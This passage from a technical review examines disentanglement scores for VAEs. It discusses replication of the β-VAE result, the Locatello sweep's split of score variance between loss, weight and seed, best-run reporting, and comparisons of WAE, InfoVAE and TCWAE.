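When a code had more dimensions than factors, the scores depended on how it used the extra dimensions. When several dimensions together encoded each factor, as a sine and a cosine can encode an angle, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. For dense linear mixtures, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although every dimension still mixed the factors. With twice as many dimensions as factors, which is typical for dSprites models, the scores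 still separated mixed from unmixed codes.

The last test scored codes unrelated to the factors. With half as many latent dimensions as samples, MCC was 0.83. MCC uses the best match among many chance correlations, so its expected score on such codes is roughly √(2 ln(m)/n) or more for m dimensions and n samples. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1, but their formula depends on more than this ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, it gives 0.21 for ten dimensions and 100 samples, but 0.04 for 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples. With ten dimensions, the value is only 0.02 for a benchmark with 10,000 labelled images, but 0.30 for a scientific study with 50 labelled samples. The measured scores were above the formula's values, so it is safer to compare a model's score with that of random codes of the same size.

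These tests show that the scores can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong for real VAEs. Joshi and colleagues did not study trained encoders, encoders that return a distribution for each input, or discrete factors, and VAE benchmarks usually involve all three. The test with correlated factors matters little for dSprites, where every combination of factors occurs once, but it matters more for scientific data, whose factors are seldom independent.

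### Matching the score to the claim

Researchers can use these scores safely if they choose one that fits their claim and check for the known ways it fails.

| Claim | Suitable scores | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent dimension responds to one factor | DCI disentanglement, InfoM | R² or informativeness, in case the code has lost factors |
| Each factor occupies one dimension | MIG, DCI completeness, InfoC | correlated or symmetrical factors; mean or sampled codes |
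| The code contains all the factors | R², DCI informativeness, InfoE | these scores do not show what single dimensions encode |
| Dimensions and factors match one to one | MCC | independent factors, as many dimensions as factors, score of random codes |
| The latent dimensions are uncorrelated | total correlation of a fitted normal distribution | mean or sampled codes; collapsed dimensions |

A code with more active dimensions than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, because perfect modularity would make at least one factor occupy several dimensions. Hsu and colleagues prioritize modularity. For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², but R² is evidence only that the code contains information about the factors. None of the scores in the table can show by itself that individual dimensions have separated correlated factors.

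### What traversals can hide

Without labels, researchers often have to rely on traversals, which show how the decoder's output changes when one latent dimension changes. Traversals don't show what determines the value the encoder gives that dimension.

Suppose that images vary in an object's horizontal position a and its size b, and the encoder computes

z₁ = a + b
z₂ = b

A decoder that inverts this uses a = z₁ − z₂ and b = z₂. If someone varies z₁ and holds z₂ fixed, the object moves sideways without changing size, so the traversal suggests the label "position" for z₁ even though z₁ also depends on size. Among real images, a larger object at the same position has a larger z₁, so a scientist who uses z₁ to compare positions will partly be comparing sizes. Varying z₂ with z₁ fixed changes both position and size, so z₂ appears to encode both, although it depends on size alone.

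Correlated data can favour such a code. Larger objects might tend to be further to the left, so that a = e − b with e independent of b. Then z₁ equals e and the two latent dimensions are independent, as most of the loss variants encourage. Re-encoding the traversal images would not reveal the problem, because the encoder maps each one back to the code that produced it. The problem would be visible in a plot of z₁ against size at a fixed position, but that plot requires labels for both factors.

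## Benchmark sweeps over losses, weights and random seeds

On datasets with known factors, researchers can train many models, score each one, and measure how much the scores depend on the loss variant, the regularisation weight and the random seed. The paper that introduced β-VAE reported a large and very stable benefit from a higher weight. Later, larger experiments found that retraining the same configuration with another seed can change a score about as much as switching to another loss.

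### The original β-VAE result and an attempt to repeat it

Higgins and colleagues evaluated their models on dSprites with the BetaVAE score, the accuracy of a classifier that identifies which factor is constant across pairs of images. A β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, and an ordinary VAE with the same networks scored 61.58%. As β increased, the score rose and then fell, with entangled codes at both ends of the range. They described the method as robust to changes of architecture, optimisation settings and dataset.

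The near-perfect score is less impressive because the classifier had to distinguish only four factors (the test left out shape), and ten principal components already scored 84.9%, far more than the ordinary VAE. In a separate test, a linear classifier predicted the factor values themselves from the β-VAE's code. It got the horizontal position (out of 32 values) right in 52% of cases and the rotation (out of 40) in 20%. With principal components, the figures were 61% for position and 6% for rotation.

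The error bars are small (±0.1 points for β = 4) partly because Higgins and colleagues discarded the lower half of their scores. If scores are normally distributed, this raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations and shrinks the spread by 40%.

Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, repeated the experiment with four seeds and kept every run. Their averages and standard deviations, in per cent, were:

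| Model | Higgins and colleagues, 4 factors | Fil and colleagues, 4 factors | Fil and colleagues, 5 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE (β = 1) | 61.6 ± 0.5 | 82.4 ± 5.8 | 64.3 ± 6.6 |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.2 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 15.8 | 74.5 ± 15.1 |
| Principal components | 84.9 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 3.9 | 69.8 ± 4.2 |
| Independent component analysis | 42.0 ± 10.6 | 83.9 ± 2.2 | 69.0 ± 1.7 |

The advantage of β = 4 over β = 1 shrank from 38 points to 7. With four runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so these runs do not show that β = 4 is better. Much of the change came from higher baseline scores. The ordinary VAE scored 21 points higher than in the original paper, and independent component analysis scored twice as high after Fil and colleagues tuned it.

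The median for β = 4 was 95.2%, so the better half of the runs averaged at least that, and dropping the worse half would have recovered most of the original result. Fil and colleagues report medians in most of their experiments to limit the influence of failed runs, but medians also hide how often runs fail.

Replacing the fully connected networks with convolutional ones improved the scores, often to close to 100% with four factors and around 90% with five. But in example traversals from models with nearly perfect scores, generally only two of the five factors looked well learned.

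### The design of the Locatello sweep

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, first ran their much larger sweep of six losses, six weights and 50 seeds on seven datasets. The 2020 version added MPI3D. Each run lasted 300,000 training steps. They fixed the weights in advance and did not adjust them after seeing results:

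| Loss variant | Setting varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | final value of the target C | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | γ | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II | λₒ | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

The ranges of scores for the six losses overlapped heavily, and no loss was consistently the best. Scores also varied widely across the 50 runs of a single configuration. On Cars3D, a good run with a bad weight often beat a bad run with a good weight.

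### How much the loss, the weight and the seed explain

Locatello and colleagues fitted two regressions for every dataset and score. The first predicted a run's score as the average for its loss, and on average it explained 37% of the variance. The second used a separate average for each of the 36 combinations of loss and weight, and explained 59%. The researchers attribute the other 41% to the seed.

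According to a caption in the 2019 paper, "hyperparameters matter more than the model choice", where "model" means the loss. The variance analysis does not support this, since the loss explained 37% of the variance and adding the weight explained another 22 percentage points. According to the 2020 version of the caption, hyperparameters and the random seed together matter more than the loss. This is correct on average, since the weight and the seed together account for 22 + 41 = 63% of the variance. But by the same arithmetic, the loss and the seed together matter more than the weight, because they account for 37 + 41 = 78%.

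The figures of 37% and 59% come from the 2019 experiments. Locatello and colleagues repeat them in the text of the 2020 version, but the values in its larger appendix table average 43% and 64%, which leaves 36% for the seed. Most of the difference comes from a seventh score, the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how little the part of the code that represents one factor moves when other factors change. Without the IRS, the averages are 38% and 60%.

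In either version, the seed has a large effect. If it accounts for 41% of the variance, the scores of two runs with the same configuration typically differ about 64% as much as those of two runs picked at random from all 1,800 on that dataset (√0.41 ≈ 0.64). A small part of the difference between runs with the same configuration is noise from computing the score on a random sample of images.

The division between loss and weight is partly arbitrary. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE share an objective, with β = 1 + γ, so the FactorVAE runs used the equivalent of β = 11 to 101, while the β-TCVAE runs used β = 1 to 10. The regression counts any difference between these two groups as an effect of the loss, although some of it may be an effect of the weight. β-VAE and β-TCVAE are both ordinary VAEs when β = 1, so the choice between these two losses makes no difference in one sixth of their runs. The weight's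 share would also have been smaller if the tested values had covered a narrower range.

### Results by dataset and score

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The figures below are averages over the seven scores in the 2020 appendix table, in per cent of the variance:

| Dataset | Loss | Added by weight | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 68 | 16 | 15 |
| Scream-dSprites | 62 | 16 | 22 |
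| MPI3D | 51 | 21 | 27 |
| dSprites | 41 | 24 | 35 |
| Color-dSprites | 39 | 28 | 33 |
| Cars3D | 31 | 16 | 53 |
| Noisy-dSprites | 28 | 13 | 59 |
| Shapes3D | 24 | 35 | 41 |

The choice of loss explains more than four times as much of the variation as the seed on SmallNORB, but half as much on Noisy-dSprites. Shapes3D is the only dataset on which the weight explains more than the loss.

The choice of loss can explain a large share of the variance in a score either because one loss does especially well or because one fails. The second may have happened on Scream-dSprites, where the loss explained 90% of the variance in the BetaVAE score and, as Locatello and colleagues note, AnnealedVAE performed poorly.

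The choice of score matters too. Averaged over the eight datasets, the shares are:

| Score | Loss | Added by weight | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| DCI disentanglement | 43 | 31 | 26 |
| FactorVAE score | 43 | 17 | 40 |
| BetaVAE score | 41 | 21 | 38 |
| Modularity | 41 | 13 | 46 |
| MIG | 35 | 28 | 37 |
| SAP | 28 | 20 | 53 |

DIP-VAE-I consistently scored lower than the other losses on the IRS, which probably explains part of the loss's large share there. Apart from the IRS, DCI disentanglement depended least on the seed.

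Across the 56 combinations of dataset and score, the loss explains the largest share of the variance in 29, the seed in 22 and the weight in five. For DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D, the loss explains 21%, the weight adds 58% and the seed accounts for the remaining 21%. At the other extreme, loss and weight together explain just 5% of the variance in the BetaVAE score on Cars3D, where their 36 combinations would explain about 2% by chance.

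These are shares of the variance, so they don't measure its size. If all runs score almost the same, the seed can account for nearly all of a variance that is too small to matter. Judging whether a method is unreliable therefore also requires the spread of the scores.

### Choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another

Most scientific datasets have no labels with which to compute these scores. A scientist might hope to tune the loss and weight on a labelled benchmark and then use the same settings on the unlabelled data. Locatello and colleagues tested this with 10,000 random trials. In each trial, they picked a seed, a dataset and a score, and chose the configuration that did best. They then compared this configuration with a randomly chosen one on a different seed. The chosen configuration did at least as well in the following percentages of trials:

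| | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Another score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes, so guessing would succeed slightly more than half the time, and the result of 52.7% is close to that. Even when tuning used labels for the dataset of interest and the same score as testing, a random configuration did better than the tuned one in 18% of trials.

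The drop from 81.9% to 62.1% on the same dataset shows that settings tuned for one score often don't do especially well on another. For example, a scientist who tunes a model for a high MIG cannot assume it will also do well on modularity.

Rankings of configurations carried over well from dSprites to Color-dSprites, but not consistently between other datasets. How well they carry over probably depends on the nature of the images as well as the number of values in each image. The same β is a weaker penalty relative to the reconstruction term when an image has more values, yet the rankings carried over to Color-dSprites even though its images have three times as many values as those in dSprites.

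*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) advises practitioners that transferring settings between datasets may help but cannot distinguish a good run from a bad one. The reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO did not reliably identify the better runs either. Later work has proposed other ways to choose runs without labels.

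### Whether higher scores helped with later tasks

Researchers hoped that disentangled codes would let a model learn new tasks from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled images. They measured efficiency as the accuracy with 100 images divided by the accuracy with 10,000.

Higher disentanglement scores correlated with higher accuracy on the dSprites datasets and, to some extent, on Shapes3D. The correlation was weak or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. It is also unclear whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy, because some scores partly measure how much information a code contains about the factors.

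Disentanglement and efficiency were not reliably related. The main exception was Shapes3D, where codes with higher DCI disentanglement or MIG were more efficient when the classifier was an ensemble of decision trees. The efficiency measure can also make an almost useless code appear efficient if its accuracy is low with both 100 and 10,000 images, as in some AnnealedVAE runs on Scream-dSprites.

Predicting single factors is a simple task, and Locatello and colleagues expect disentanglement to matter more when a task depends on how the code stores information. They cite studies that found benefits for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

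### Limits of the sweep

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that all their data were images, most of them synthetic, with a small number of independent factors whose values were equally common. Scientific data usually have correlated factors and rare cases, so the shares of variance could be quite different there.

Within each loss they varied only the weight, so the 41% of variation attributed to the seed was measured with the network, latent size, optimiser, batch size and reconstruction loss all held fixed. Results from two laboratories that use the same loss and weight may differ more, since their networks will often differ too. The improvement Fil and colleagues saw with convolutional networks suggests that architecture can have a substantial effect.

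Using the same set-up for every loss may also have put some at a disadvantage. All runs used batches of 64 images, while the original papers used 400 for DIP-VAE and 2,048 for β-TCVAE. Batch size affects the bias of β-TCVAE's estimate of total correlation, although Locatello and colleagues cite a test by Chen and colleagues in which small batches did not significantly hurt performance. Locatello's team also wrote all the methods and scores from scratch because few official implementations were available.

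Finally, six fixed weights may have missed the best value for a particular loss and dataset. Hsu and colleagues tuned their baselines, but neither β-VAE nor β-TCVAE, which penalizes total correlation more specifically, was consistently ahead in their results.

### Later sweeps and the number of seeds

Fil and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of β > 1 extends to harder images. On a rendered version of MPI3D, the best median BetaVAE score came from β = 0.1, followed by β = 1. They suggest that a model has to reconstruct the images well before it can disentangle their factors. This fits the collapse thresholds in linear models, where factors that change only a few pixels disappear from the code first as β rises. The objects in MPI3D are small, so even β = 1 may remove some of their factors. However, Fil and colleagues used only three seeds on this dataset and acknowledge that this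 weakens their conclusions.

*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on five datasets with three seeds each, 90 runs in total. The models were an ordinary VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-II and VQ-VAE, which replaces continuous codes with entries from a learned list. No model was best on all five datasets. β-VAE did worse on complex datasets, which Roy and colleagues attribute to a shortage of capacity when the number of factors approaches the number of latent dimensions.

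Roy and colleagues also measured how strongly each latent dimension affects the output. They set one dimension to a fixed value, decoded the altered code, and calculated the squared change in the image. Within each dataset, the average effect tended to be weaker in models with higher DCI disentanglement. They attribute this to the penalty on the KL term, which suppresses some dimensions and leaves the information in the others. If so, part of the pattern comes from averaging, because a suppressed dimension has almost no effect on the image and lowers the average even if the active dimensions are as influential as before.

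Three seeds are enough to detect only very large differences between models. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations (between seeds) with a probability of 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 16/d² runs per model:

| Runs per model | Smallest difference likely to be detected |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 50 | 0.6 standard deviations |

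The figure for three runs is optimistic, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. In Simon and colleagues' β-VAE experiments on Shapes3D, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that much variation and three runs each, two models would have to differ by more than 0.4 to be told apart. Roy and colleagues' finding that no model is best on every dataset is therefore more secure than any ranking on a single dataset, but it is still weaker than it looks, because chance can produce different winners on different datasets when the models are equally good.

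### Reporting the best run

A paper that reports only the best run or configuration can make a method look more reliable than it is. For normally distributed scores, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing one method's best run with another's average run therefore favours the first, even if the two are equally good.

Applying the same rule to both methods does not solve the problem, because it rewards variability. Suppose that method A has a mean score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and method B a mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05:

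| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average run | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Expected best of ten runs | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Someone who trains each method once has only a 26% chance of getting a higher score from method A, but A appears better if both papers report their best run.

Small gains in recent papers are hard to interpret because picking the best of several seeds can produce gains of similar size. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, adds a constraint that encourages each latent dimension to take a wide range of values. On dSprites, this method had the highest FactorVAE score of the β-VAE variants compared, 0.891 versus 0.847. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.03, picking the best of ten runs would raise a score by about 0.046, slightly more than this gap. Shi also reports a 38% lower reconstruction error for the best configuration,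 and notes that the reduction varied across configurations.

Locatello and colleagues also object to best-case results on practical grounds. A good score from some weight and seed shows that a good model exists, but does not help anyone find it. A scientist with unlabelled data can train ten models but cannot compute their disentanglement scores to pick the best. The distribution of scores across seeds, including how often a run fails, is more useful to that scientist than the maximum.

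## Experiments with InfoVAE and Wasserstein autoencoders

Neither the large sweep by Locatello and colleagues nor the smaller comparison by Roy and colleagues included InfoVAE or the Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE), so the sweep's conclusions about losses, weights and seeds may not hold for these two models. The evidence below comes from separate papers, most of which proposed a new method and used existing ones as baselines. Their WAE results differ sharply, probably because some WAEs had noise in the encoder and others had almost none.

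### What the InfoVAE experiments measured

InfoVAE has one weight for mutual information (α) and another for the match between the aggregate posterior and the prior (λ). Zhao and colleagues compared it with other models on log-likelihood, sample quality, and semi-supervised learning, where only some training examples have labels. They report that the version with an MMD penalty did at least as well as the others on each measure, and that it had more accurate posteriors and codes that stayed informative when the decoder was very flexible. InfoVAE was designed to make these last two improvements, but none of the measures shows whether individual latent dimensions match individual factors.

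Zhao and colleagues' theory gives little reason to expect a larger λ to help with that. They prove that for α below 1, any positive λ and a given amount of mutual information, the objective is optimal when the model reproduces the data distribution and the encoder returns the exact posterior. This optimum is the same for every λ, but real networks fall short of it, and λ then influences which error they reduce first. Zhao and colleagues recommend a λ that makes the loss on the data about as large as the loss on the codes. A suitable λ therefore depends on the number of pixels and the decoder's noise, and there is no reason to expect the same value to suit another dataset.

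### What noise in the encoder does for a WAE

*On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Rubenstein, Schölkopf and Tolstikhin, 2018) compares deterministic and random encoders in WAEs trained on images that differ only in the brightness of a grey square. The code had two dimensions, and the prior was uniform over a square.

With a deterministic encoder, the codes formed a curve that curled up to fill the region, because the penalty favours filling it but the data vary along only one dimension. Larger batches made the curls tighter. Images of quite different brightness can end up on neighbouring turns of the curve, so distances between codes are misleading. With a random encoder, each image occupied a thin, tall box. One dimension encoded brightness and the other contained only noise.

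This did not carry over to photographs of faces (CelebA), where the random encoders became almost deterministic. In most dimensions, the logarithm of the posterior variance was typically below −10, which means a variance below 0.00005. Rubenstein and colleagues were unsure whether the optimisation or the MMD was to blame. They kept the noise alive with an extra penalty, averaged over the inputs:

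λ₁·Σᵢ |ln sᵢ²|

where sᵢ² is the posterior variance in dimension i. The penalty is zero when the variance is 1. A dimension with that much noise can match a standard normal prior only if its mean code is zero for every input, so it carries no information.

The penalty also restores the pressure to reduce the mutual information I(x;z), which the WAE objective had removed. Suppose the aggregate posterior matches the standard normal prior exactly. The mutual information is the entropy of the aggregate posterior minus the average entropy of the individual posteriors. For diagonal normal posteriors, this difference equals −½·E[Σᵢ ln sᵢ²]. The variances cannot exceed 1 in this case, so the penalty equals 2λ₁·I(x;z). The KL term of a β-VAE equals I(x;z) under the same condition, so a WAE with λ₁ = β/2 penalises mutual information as strongly as the β-VAE does. Rubenstein and colleagues write that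 β and λ₁ cannot be compared directly, which is right without an exact match to the prior. But their penalised WAE is considerably closer to a β-VAE than to the original WAE.

### WAE against β-VAE on dSprites

Rubenstein and colleagues then repeated the dSprites experiment of Higgins and colleagues, with fully connected networks and 16 latent dimensions. They trained ten β-VAEs at each of nine values of β from 1 to 100. They also trained two kinds of WAE at nine values of λ₁ from 0 to 12. One kind had a normal prior and normal noise, and the other had a uniform prior and uniform noise. As in the original experiment, they scored each run three times and discarded the lower half of the scores for each setting.

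| | β-VAE | WAE |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reconstruction error among runs with a four-factor score above 98% | 114.8 | 40.8 |
| Best five-factor score | 85.4% | 98.8% |
| Reconstruction error of the run with that score | 156.1 | 94.0 |

The WAE did better on both measures, but each figure comes from one selected run, so the table doesn't show how a typical run performs. Each kind of model received roughly equal tuning, but there were two kinds of WAE, so the best WAE was chosen from 180 candidates and the best β-VAE from 90. This probably doesn't explain a gap of 13 points. The network may matter more, since the convolutional β-VAEs of Fil and colleagues scored around 90% on five factors.

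The WAEs also differed from the β-VAEs in a way unrelated to optimal transport. Rubenstein and colleagues limited the WAE's mean codes to values between −1 and 1 in every dimension, but they describe no such limit for the β-VAEs. This confines the codes to a cube, which looks different after a rotation of, say, 45 degrees. The two position factors in dSprites fill a square evenly, so a cube-shaped latent space may help the axes line up with them. Testing a β-VAE with the same limits would have shown how much of the WAEs' advantage came from the cube.

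The argument that a WAE has no preferred axes applies to deterministic encoders and a prior that is the same in every direction. The WAEs that scored well had diagonal noise, a penalty to preserve that noise, and bounded codes, so their results do not contradict the argument.

### A WAE that penalises total correlation

Gaujac, Feige and Barber (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with the Wasserstein Autoencoder*, replaced the MMD with the KL divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior, and gave its two parts separate weights. Their total-correlation WAE (TCWAE) minimises

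E[‖x − G(z)‖²] + β·KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + γ·Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

This resembles β-TCVAE without the charge for mutual information. One version estimates the two penalties with β-TCVAE's batch formula, and the other uses a discriminator, as FactorVAE does. All models had ten latent dimensions, diagonal normal encoders and the architecture of the Locatello sweep. The mutual information gap (MIG), averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations, was:

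| Model | dSprites | Noisy-dSprites | Scream-dSprites | SmallNORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAE with MMD | left out | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| TCWAE, batch formula | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.08 | 0.32 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| TCWAE, discriminator | 0.18 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| FactorVAE | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.00 |

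The plain WAE's MIG was close to zero on all three datasets in the table. Gaujac and colleagues omitted its dSprites results because they were much worse and, in their view, meaningless. On SmallNORB, only its traversals did not look disentangled. This WAE had a random encoder but, unlike the WAEs of Rubenstein and colleagues, no penalty to preserve the noise. If the noise vanished, as it did on CelebA, the loss would not have favoured one direction of the axes over another.

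The weight λ may also have been too small. The selected values were 2, 6 and 2. On Noisy-dSprites, the TCWAEs reached a lower MMD than the WAE, although only the WAE was trained to reduce it.

The TCWAE with the batch formula had the highest MIG on three datasets, but its lead was clear only on dSprites, where it beat β-TCVAE by 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.02. Its lead was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.05 on Scream-dSprites, and smaller than the standard error on Noisy-dSprites. On dSprites it also reconstructed images less accurately, with an error of 35.0 compared with 14.3 for β-TCVAE and 8.2 for FactorVAE, and β-TCVAE had the best FactorVAE score.

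Gaujac and colleagues tried 36 combinations of β and γ for each TCWAE but only six weights for each rival model. Luck from trying more settings would not be enough to explain the dSprites lead. If all settings were equally good and a model's standard deviation between seeds were 0.05, picking the best of 36 five-run averages instead of the best of six would add only about 0.02 to the score. But a second weight can bring real improvements, and β-TCVAE might have gained from one too. The TCWAEs also used squared error for reconstruction, which Gaujac and colleagues credit for a better trade-off on colour images, so the reconstruction loss is another possible cause of the differences.

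The batch formula itself may explain part of the difference between the two TCWAEs. For a dataset of N images and a batch of B, it estimates the density of the aggregate posterior at a code zᵢ as

q(zᵢ) ≈ (1/(NB))·Σⱼ q(zᵢ|xⱼ)

If the posteriors in the batch hardly overlap, only the term with j = i matters, and ln q(zᵢ) is approximately ln q(zᵢ|xᵢ) − ln(NB). With β = γ, the penalty then becomes β times the ordinary KL term, minus a constant that does not affect training. The TCWAE is then effectively a β-VAE, and it penalises the information that the code carries about the input. This would keep noise in the code, which would fit the higher MIG and worse reconstructions on dSprites.

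### Sensitivity to the number of latent dimensions

A deterministic WAE cannot fill spare dimensions with noise as a β-VAE can, so a code with too many dimensions leaves large holes where the decoder has had no training. Rubenstein and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares image features of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Averages over five runs were:

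| Latent dimensions | Deterministic encoder | Random encoder, no noise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| 64 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| 128 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| 256 | 147.6 | 139.8 |

The reconstruction error kept falling as the latent size grew, so the problem could not be detected from it. With a well-chosen λ₁, a random encoder with 256 latent dimensions produced pictures about as good as those of the best deterministic model, and reconstructed its inputs better. Rubenstein and colleagues admit that this means searching for the right λ₁ instead of the right latent size.

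Dai and Wipf found that WAEs with an MMD penalty were much more sensitive to latent size than VAEs. They trained every model ten times with 64 latent dimensions and no tuning. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the WAE had an FID of 115, while four VAEs with different decoders or posteriors scored between 17 and 55. On CelebA, the WAE's 63 was within the VAEs' range of 53 to 66. They attribute the WAE's poor result on MNIST to the simplicity of the images, which need far fewer than 64 dimensions. When they varied the latent size on CelebA and on small pictures of clothing, the VAEs stayed fairly stable once the latent size was large enough, but the WAE did not. They concede that tuning the WAE for each dataset might have helped.

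FID is computed from generated pictures, so these results are only indirect evidence about the codes. The grey squares give more direct evidence, since adding one unnecessary dimension turned a simple ordering by brightness into a tangled curve.

### Kernel width and the meaning of λ

The scale of an MMD penalty depends on the kernel's width as well as the latent size. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2w²)) with width w, a common rule sets w² equal to the number of latent dimensions d. For batches of 100 codes that already match the prior, the formula from Rustamov gives these standard deviations for the squared MMD:

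| Latent dimensions | w² = d | w² = d/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 64 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Relative to this noise, a λ of 10 with the wider kernel corresponds to a λ of about 36 with the narrower kernel for an 8-dimensional code, and about 420 for a 64-dimensional code.

The kernel's width also determines which departures from the prior the penalty can detect. Rustamov compared batches of normally distributed codes with batches of uniform codes that had the same means and variances. In eight dimensions, the average squared MMDs of the two kinds of batch differed by 0.09 standard deviations with w² = d and by 2.0 with w² = d/8. For codes from an autoencoder trained on MNIST, the differences were 0.5 and 5.0. The common rule, w² = d, was never a good choice in these tests. Whether clusters or gaps appear on a latent map can therefore depend on the kernel, because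 a WAE with too wide a kernel may keep some that a narrower kernel would have pushed it to remove.

An outlier on the map of a WAE is not necessarily an unusual object. The reconstruction term can push a few codes outwards, because inputs are easier to tell apart where there are few other codes, and the penalty hardly pulls them back. When Rustamov moved one code in a batch of 100 very far from the rest, none of the penalties tested could detect it, including one with the inverse multiquadratic kernel that Tolstikhin and colleagues preferred. Rustamov proposed rescaling the codes in each batch to mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. In a test on MNIST, this removed the outliers and lowered the reconstruction error.

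### β-VAE, InfoVAE and WAE on the same data

Cha and Thiyagalingam (2022), in *Disentangling Autoencoders (DAE)*, compared all three losses while introducing an autoencoder without a penalty term. They made four related datasets of simple images in which an object's position varies, either alone or together with its brightness, its shape or both. They also used Shapes3D, pictures of teapots and pictures of faces. For each loss, they report the weight that gave the best results and the scores at that weight. The DCI scores below use random forests to predict the factors:

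| Dataset | Best λ, WAE | Best λ, InfoVAE | Best β, β-VAE | DCI, WAE | DCI, InfoVAE | DCI, VAE | DCI, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 100 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Position, brightness | 50 | 100 | 64 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Position, shape | 30 | 100 | 64 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Position, brightness, shape | 50 | 500 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
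| Shapes3D | 50 | 100 | 64 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Faces | 50 | 2,000 | 16 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Across the four related datasets, the best λ varied by a factor of 50 for the WAE, 5 for InfoVAE and 4 for β-VAE. Part of this variation may come from the latent size. Cha and Thiyagalingam set it to the number of factors, so it rose from two to four, which changed the scale of the MMD. The best weight may also be poorly determined, since small differences between runs can decide which weight scores best, and Cha and Thiyagalingam report no spread over seeds.

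InfoVAE scored about the same as the ordinary VAE. Including the teapots, its DCI score was higher on three datasets and lower on four, and the difference was never more than 0.13. One would expect this if the posterior noise matters most, because Cha and Thiyagalingam used InfoVAE with α = 0, which keeps the weight of the KL term at 1 however large λ becomes. In the β-VAE, tuning raised that weight to between 16 and 64 on the datasets in the table. The MMD penalty discourages dependence between dimensions, but this brought no consistent gain here, though the kernel may have been too insensitive to detect much of the dependence.

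Two other comparisons are harder to interpret. In *The Variational InfoMax AutoEncoder*, Crescimanna and Graham (2019) tried many weights, then set both β and λ to 10 for the simpler datasets and 100 for colour images. Equal weights do not make the penalties equal, because β multiplies a KL term that can reach tens of nats, while λ multiplies an MMD that cannot exceed 2 if the kernel never exceeds 1.

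Ezukwoke and colleagues trained their models on only 737 of the 737,280 dSprites images, with β fixed at 10 and InfoVAE's λ at 1,000. They tuned their own method by extensive trial and error, which put the baselines at a disadvantage. InfoVAE had about twice the MIG of β-VAE (0.15 against 0.08) but lower modularity (0.76 against 0.88), and these are also single scores. The β-VAE had a KL term of 35 and almost perfect reconstruction, while the ordinary VAE had a KL term of 3 and a much larger reconstruction error. Raising β should lower the KL term and worsen reconstruction, so probably either the two models differed in more than β or at least one had not finished training.

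None of these comparisons shows how much InfoVAE's disentanglement scores vary between seeds. For the plain WAE with an MMD penalty, the only such figures here come from Gaujac and colleagues, who found scores consistently close to zero across five seeds.

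## Experiments that change the data or the reconstruction error

The comparisons so far varied the penalty, its weight and the seed, but mostly did not change the data or the reconstruction error. If the data and the reconstruction error help align the latent axes with the factors, changing either one should change the disentanglement scores even when the penalty and its weight stay the same.

### Small changes to the images

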